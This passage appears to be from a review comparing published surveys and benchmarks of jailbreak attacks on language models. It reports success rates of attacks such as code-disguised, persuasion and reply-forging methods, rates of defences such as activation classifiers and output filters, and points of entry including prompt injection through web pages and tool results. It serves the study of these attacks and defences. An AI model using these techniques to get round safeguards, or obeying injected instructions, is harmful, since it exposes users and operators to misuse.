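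The researchers then tested whether their list could help GPT-5 detect attacks. In 91 conversations that had ended in a successful jailbreak, GPT-5 spotted 66% of the attempts without the list and 78% with it. All 91 contained attacks, so the test can't show whether the list also causes false alarms. Even with the list, GPT-5 identified only 26% of the technique families that people had labelled, so the categories may be hard to apply consistently.

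### Rerunning the attacks

In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the average attack success rate per model ranged from 16.8% for o1-mini to 61.9% for a small Mistral model. They describe a "qualitative leap" in robustness and attribute it to models that reason about safety rules, more red teaming and layered safeguards. But Qwen3-235B, one of the newest models they tested, averaged 61.8%, slightly more than GPT-3.5 at 59.2%, so the leap seems limited to certain developers rather than shared by all newer models.

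They also measure how evenly an attack succeeds across models, with an index called CIPA. Add up the attack's success rates on all *N* models, and let $s_i$ be the share of that total that comes from model $i$. The index is the sum of the squared shares:

$$\text{CIPA} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2$$

An attack scores 0.10 if it succeeds equally often on all ten models, and 1 if it succeeds on only one. ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, scores 0.11. LLM-Adaptive, which pushes a model to begin with a fixed agreeing phrase, has a similar average success rate but scores 0.16, because it succeeds at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four.

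The most effective of Xu and colleagues' five defences was Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On two small models, it cut the success rate by at least 96% for 11 of the 13 attacks. It did far worse against ActorBreaker (32% and 46%) and translated requests (20% and 49%). The researchers note that such defences still need testing against attackers who know about them.

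Hong and colleagues ran 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence on the same 100 harmful requests. They also recorded which requests each model answered with no attack, so the change in its success rate can be split into two parts:

$$\text{rate under attack} = \text{plain rate} + \text{newly broken} - \text{lost}$$

An attack that rewrites a harmful request can also stop a model from giving a harmful answer it would have given to the plain request. Six models available only through a company's interface gave harmful answers to an average of 10.3% of plain requests. The attacks added 20.4 percentage points and removed 4.2, for an average success rate of 26.5%. Five small open models started at 36.0%, and the same attacks added 21.2 points and removed 20.3, for a rate of about 37%. The small models lost many more harmful answers, often because they couldn't follow a request hidden in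 code or scrambled text. On Ministral-8B, the average attack lowered the rate from 55.2% to 24.8%. A low success rate can therefore mean that a model failed to understand the prompt.

The next table gives their results for the six closed-access models. CodeChameleon hides a request in a coding task, DRA has the model reassemble a disguised request, and GPTFuzzer generates variations on ready-made templates.

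| Model | Plain request | Average of 16 attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 4.7% | 41.8% (GPTFuzzer) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3% | 9.2% | 36.0% (DRA) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 11.0% | 68.0% (CodeChameleon) |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 38.9% | 94.0% (CodeChameleon) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 26% | 46.1% | 86.0% (CodeChameleon) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 49.2% | 91.0% (DRA) |

The averages don't show how badly Claude Sonnet 4 did against one attack. Even the highest rate may understate the risk. Gemini 3 Flash looks fairly robust here, but it gave unsafe answers to 81.0% of the literary rewrites by Galisai's group. The requests and judges differed, but a fixed set of published attacks can evidently miss a large weakness.

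The set-up affected the results in other ways. One attack succeeded on 27% of requests to Qwen3-8B when that model helped to write the prompts, and on 61% when an older chat model, Vicuna-13B, did. The apparent advantages of some categories of attack over others reversed when the researchers left out a single method. The researchers also had HarmBench's classifier judge the same saved answers twice. It classified 83% to 94% of them as harmful when given the attack prompt, and 3% to 18% when given the original request.

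The strongest defence on the closed-access models was an output filter, which cut the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7% but also cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. These results are weak evidence about output filters in general, because by default this one replaces any answer in which it finds no refusal phrase. A more promising method, PrimeGuard, assesses the intent and risk of a request before deciding how to handle it. On the small open models, it lowered the success rate from 37.9% to 6.9%, while scores fell by 4 points on multiple-choice questions and by 10 to 12 points on tests of following instructions. An optimised safety prompt slightly raised the success rate, to 41.2%, although results from another judge showed no clear effect.

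### Where do SIJ and PAP belong?

SQL Injection Jailbreak (SIJ) forges the start of the model's reply, and persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) give the model reasons to comply. The table classifies SIJ using each survey's definitions, because none of the surveys includes it as a worked example.

| Survey | SIJ | PAP |
|---|---|---|
| Rababah and colleagues | Jailbreaking, closest to "attention shifting" | Jailbreaking by social engineering |
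| Schulhoff and colleagues | Jailbreaking | Jailbreaking |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Goal conflict, as "prefix injection" | Persuasion |
| Xu and colleagues | Probably "flaw-based" | "Strategy-based" |
| Hong and colleagues | "Learning mechanism exploits" | Intent concealment, and psychological manipulation |

SIJ is hard to classify because its name describes its method, while "jailbreaking" describes its goal. The closest category comes from Hong and colleagues, who classify Virtual Context, a similar forgery, as an exploit of how models process text. Rababah and colleagues describe the same trick only as a weakness in a defence. An application can put a user's text between XML tags to mark it as data, but the user can type the closing tag, as the library visitor typed a quotation mark, so the application first has to neutralise any tags in the user's text.

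PAP is easier to recognise but no easier to classify. Xu and colleagues give each attack one category, according to its main mechanism. They group PAP with DAN and several code-based attacks, and PAIR with attacks written by another model. However, PAIR's attacker also uses persuasion, and PAP also needs a model to write its prompts. Hong and colleagues allow several labels for each attack, which avoids this choice but makes category averages harder to interpret.

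Studies disagree on how well persuasion works, however surveys categorize it. PAP averaged a 48.6% success rate in tests by Xu and colleagues. Hong and colleagues tested what appears to be a version of it, with GPT-4o-mini writing the prompts, and it averaged 6.2% on closed-access models, lower than the rate for plain requests. On DeepSeek-V3, which both groups tested, Xu's group reported 63.5%, while the spread of Hong's results implies at most about 21%. The number of prompts tried per request may explain much of the gap. Hong's group logged one call per request, while Xu's group used about 13,800 tokens per request on a small Llama model, enough for many prompts.

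### Points of entry

Together, the surveys describe six places where an attack can enter a language-model application or extract something from it.

| Point of entry | What the attacker can do | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| User's text | Reword, disguise or argue for a request | All four groups that ran tests |
| Conversation history | Add false premises, invented examples or gradual steps | Giarrusso and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
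| System prompt | Extract hidden instructions, then copy them or use them to build a jailbreak | Rababah and colleagues; Giarrusso and colleagues |
| Retrieved documents | Plant instructions in a web page or another source | None |
| Tools | Hide instructions in results, or get harmful text written into a tool call | None |
| Images and files | Hide instructions in a picture or an uploaded document | None |

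The last three matter most for agents. Rababah and colleagues give the example of a web page that makes a summary send readers to a phishing site. Tools also weaken the common defence of checking a model's output because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a check can't undo an action that a tool has already carried out. ChatInject shows, using forged tool results, that researchers can measure such attacks, but none of the four groups that ran tests did so.

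### Which conclusions hold up?

The surveys agree that no defence is complete. The tests support this for the models they covered, since every closed-access model that Hong et al. tested complied with at least 36% of requests under some attack. Schulhoff et al. and Xu et al. also agree that separate detectors usually work better than added safety instructions. The best evidence for this is that Self-Reminder, a safety prompt, cut PAP's success by 94% on Llama-3-8B but by only 1% on Mistral. As with SIJ, the reminder did little for a model that did not already tend to refuse.

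The evidence that newer models are safer is mixed. GPT-5.2 was far more robust than GPT-4.1 under the same attacks, which is better evidence than the comparison of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on seven questions. Qwen3-235B is a clear counterexample. Most of the other models tested have since been replaced, and none of the five surveys includes tests of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

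Testing newer models alone would not fill some other gaps. Hong and colleagues tested the most recent models, but only with single-turn attacks, and Xu and colleagues found a multi-turn attack to be among the most widely effective. Hong and colleagues also did not check their main judge against human labels. The surveys contain little about how often people use these attacks outside research, or whether the resulting answers would help someone cause harm.
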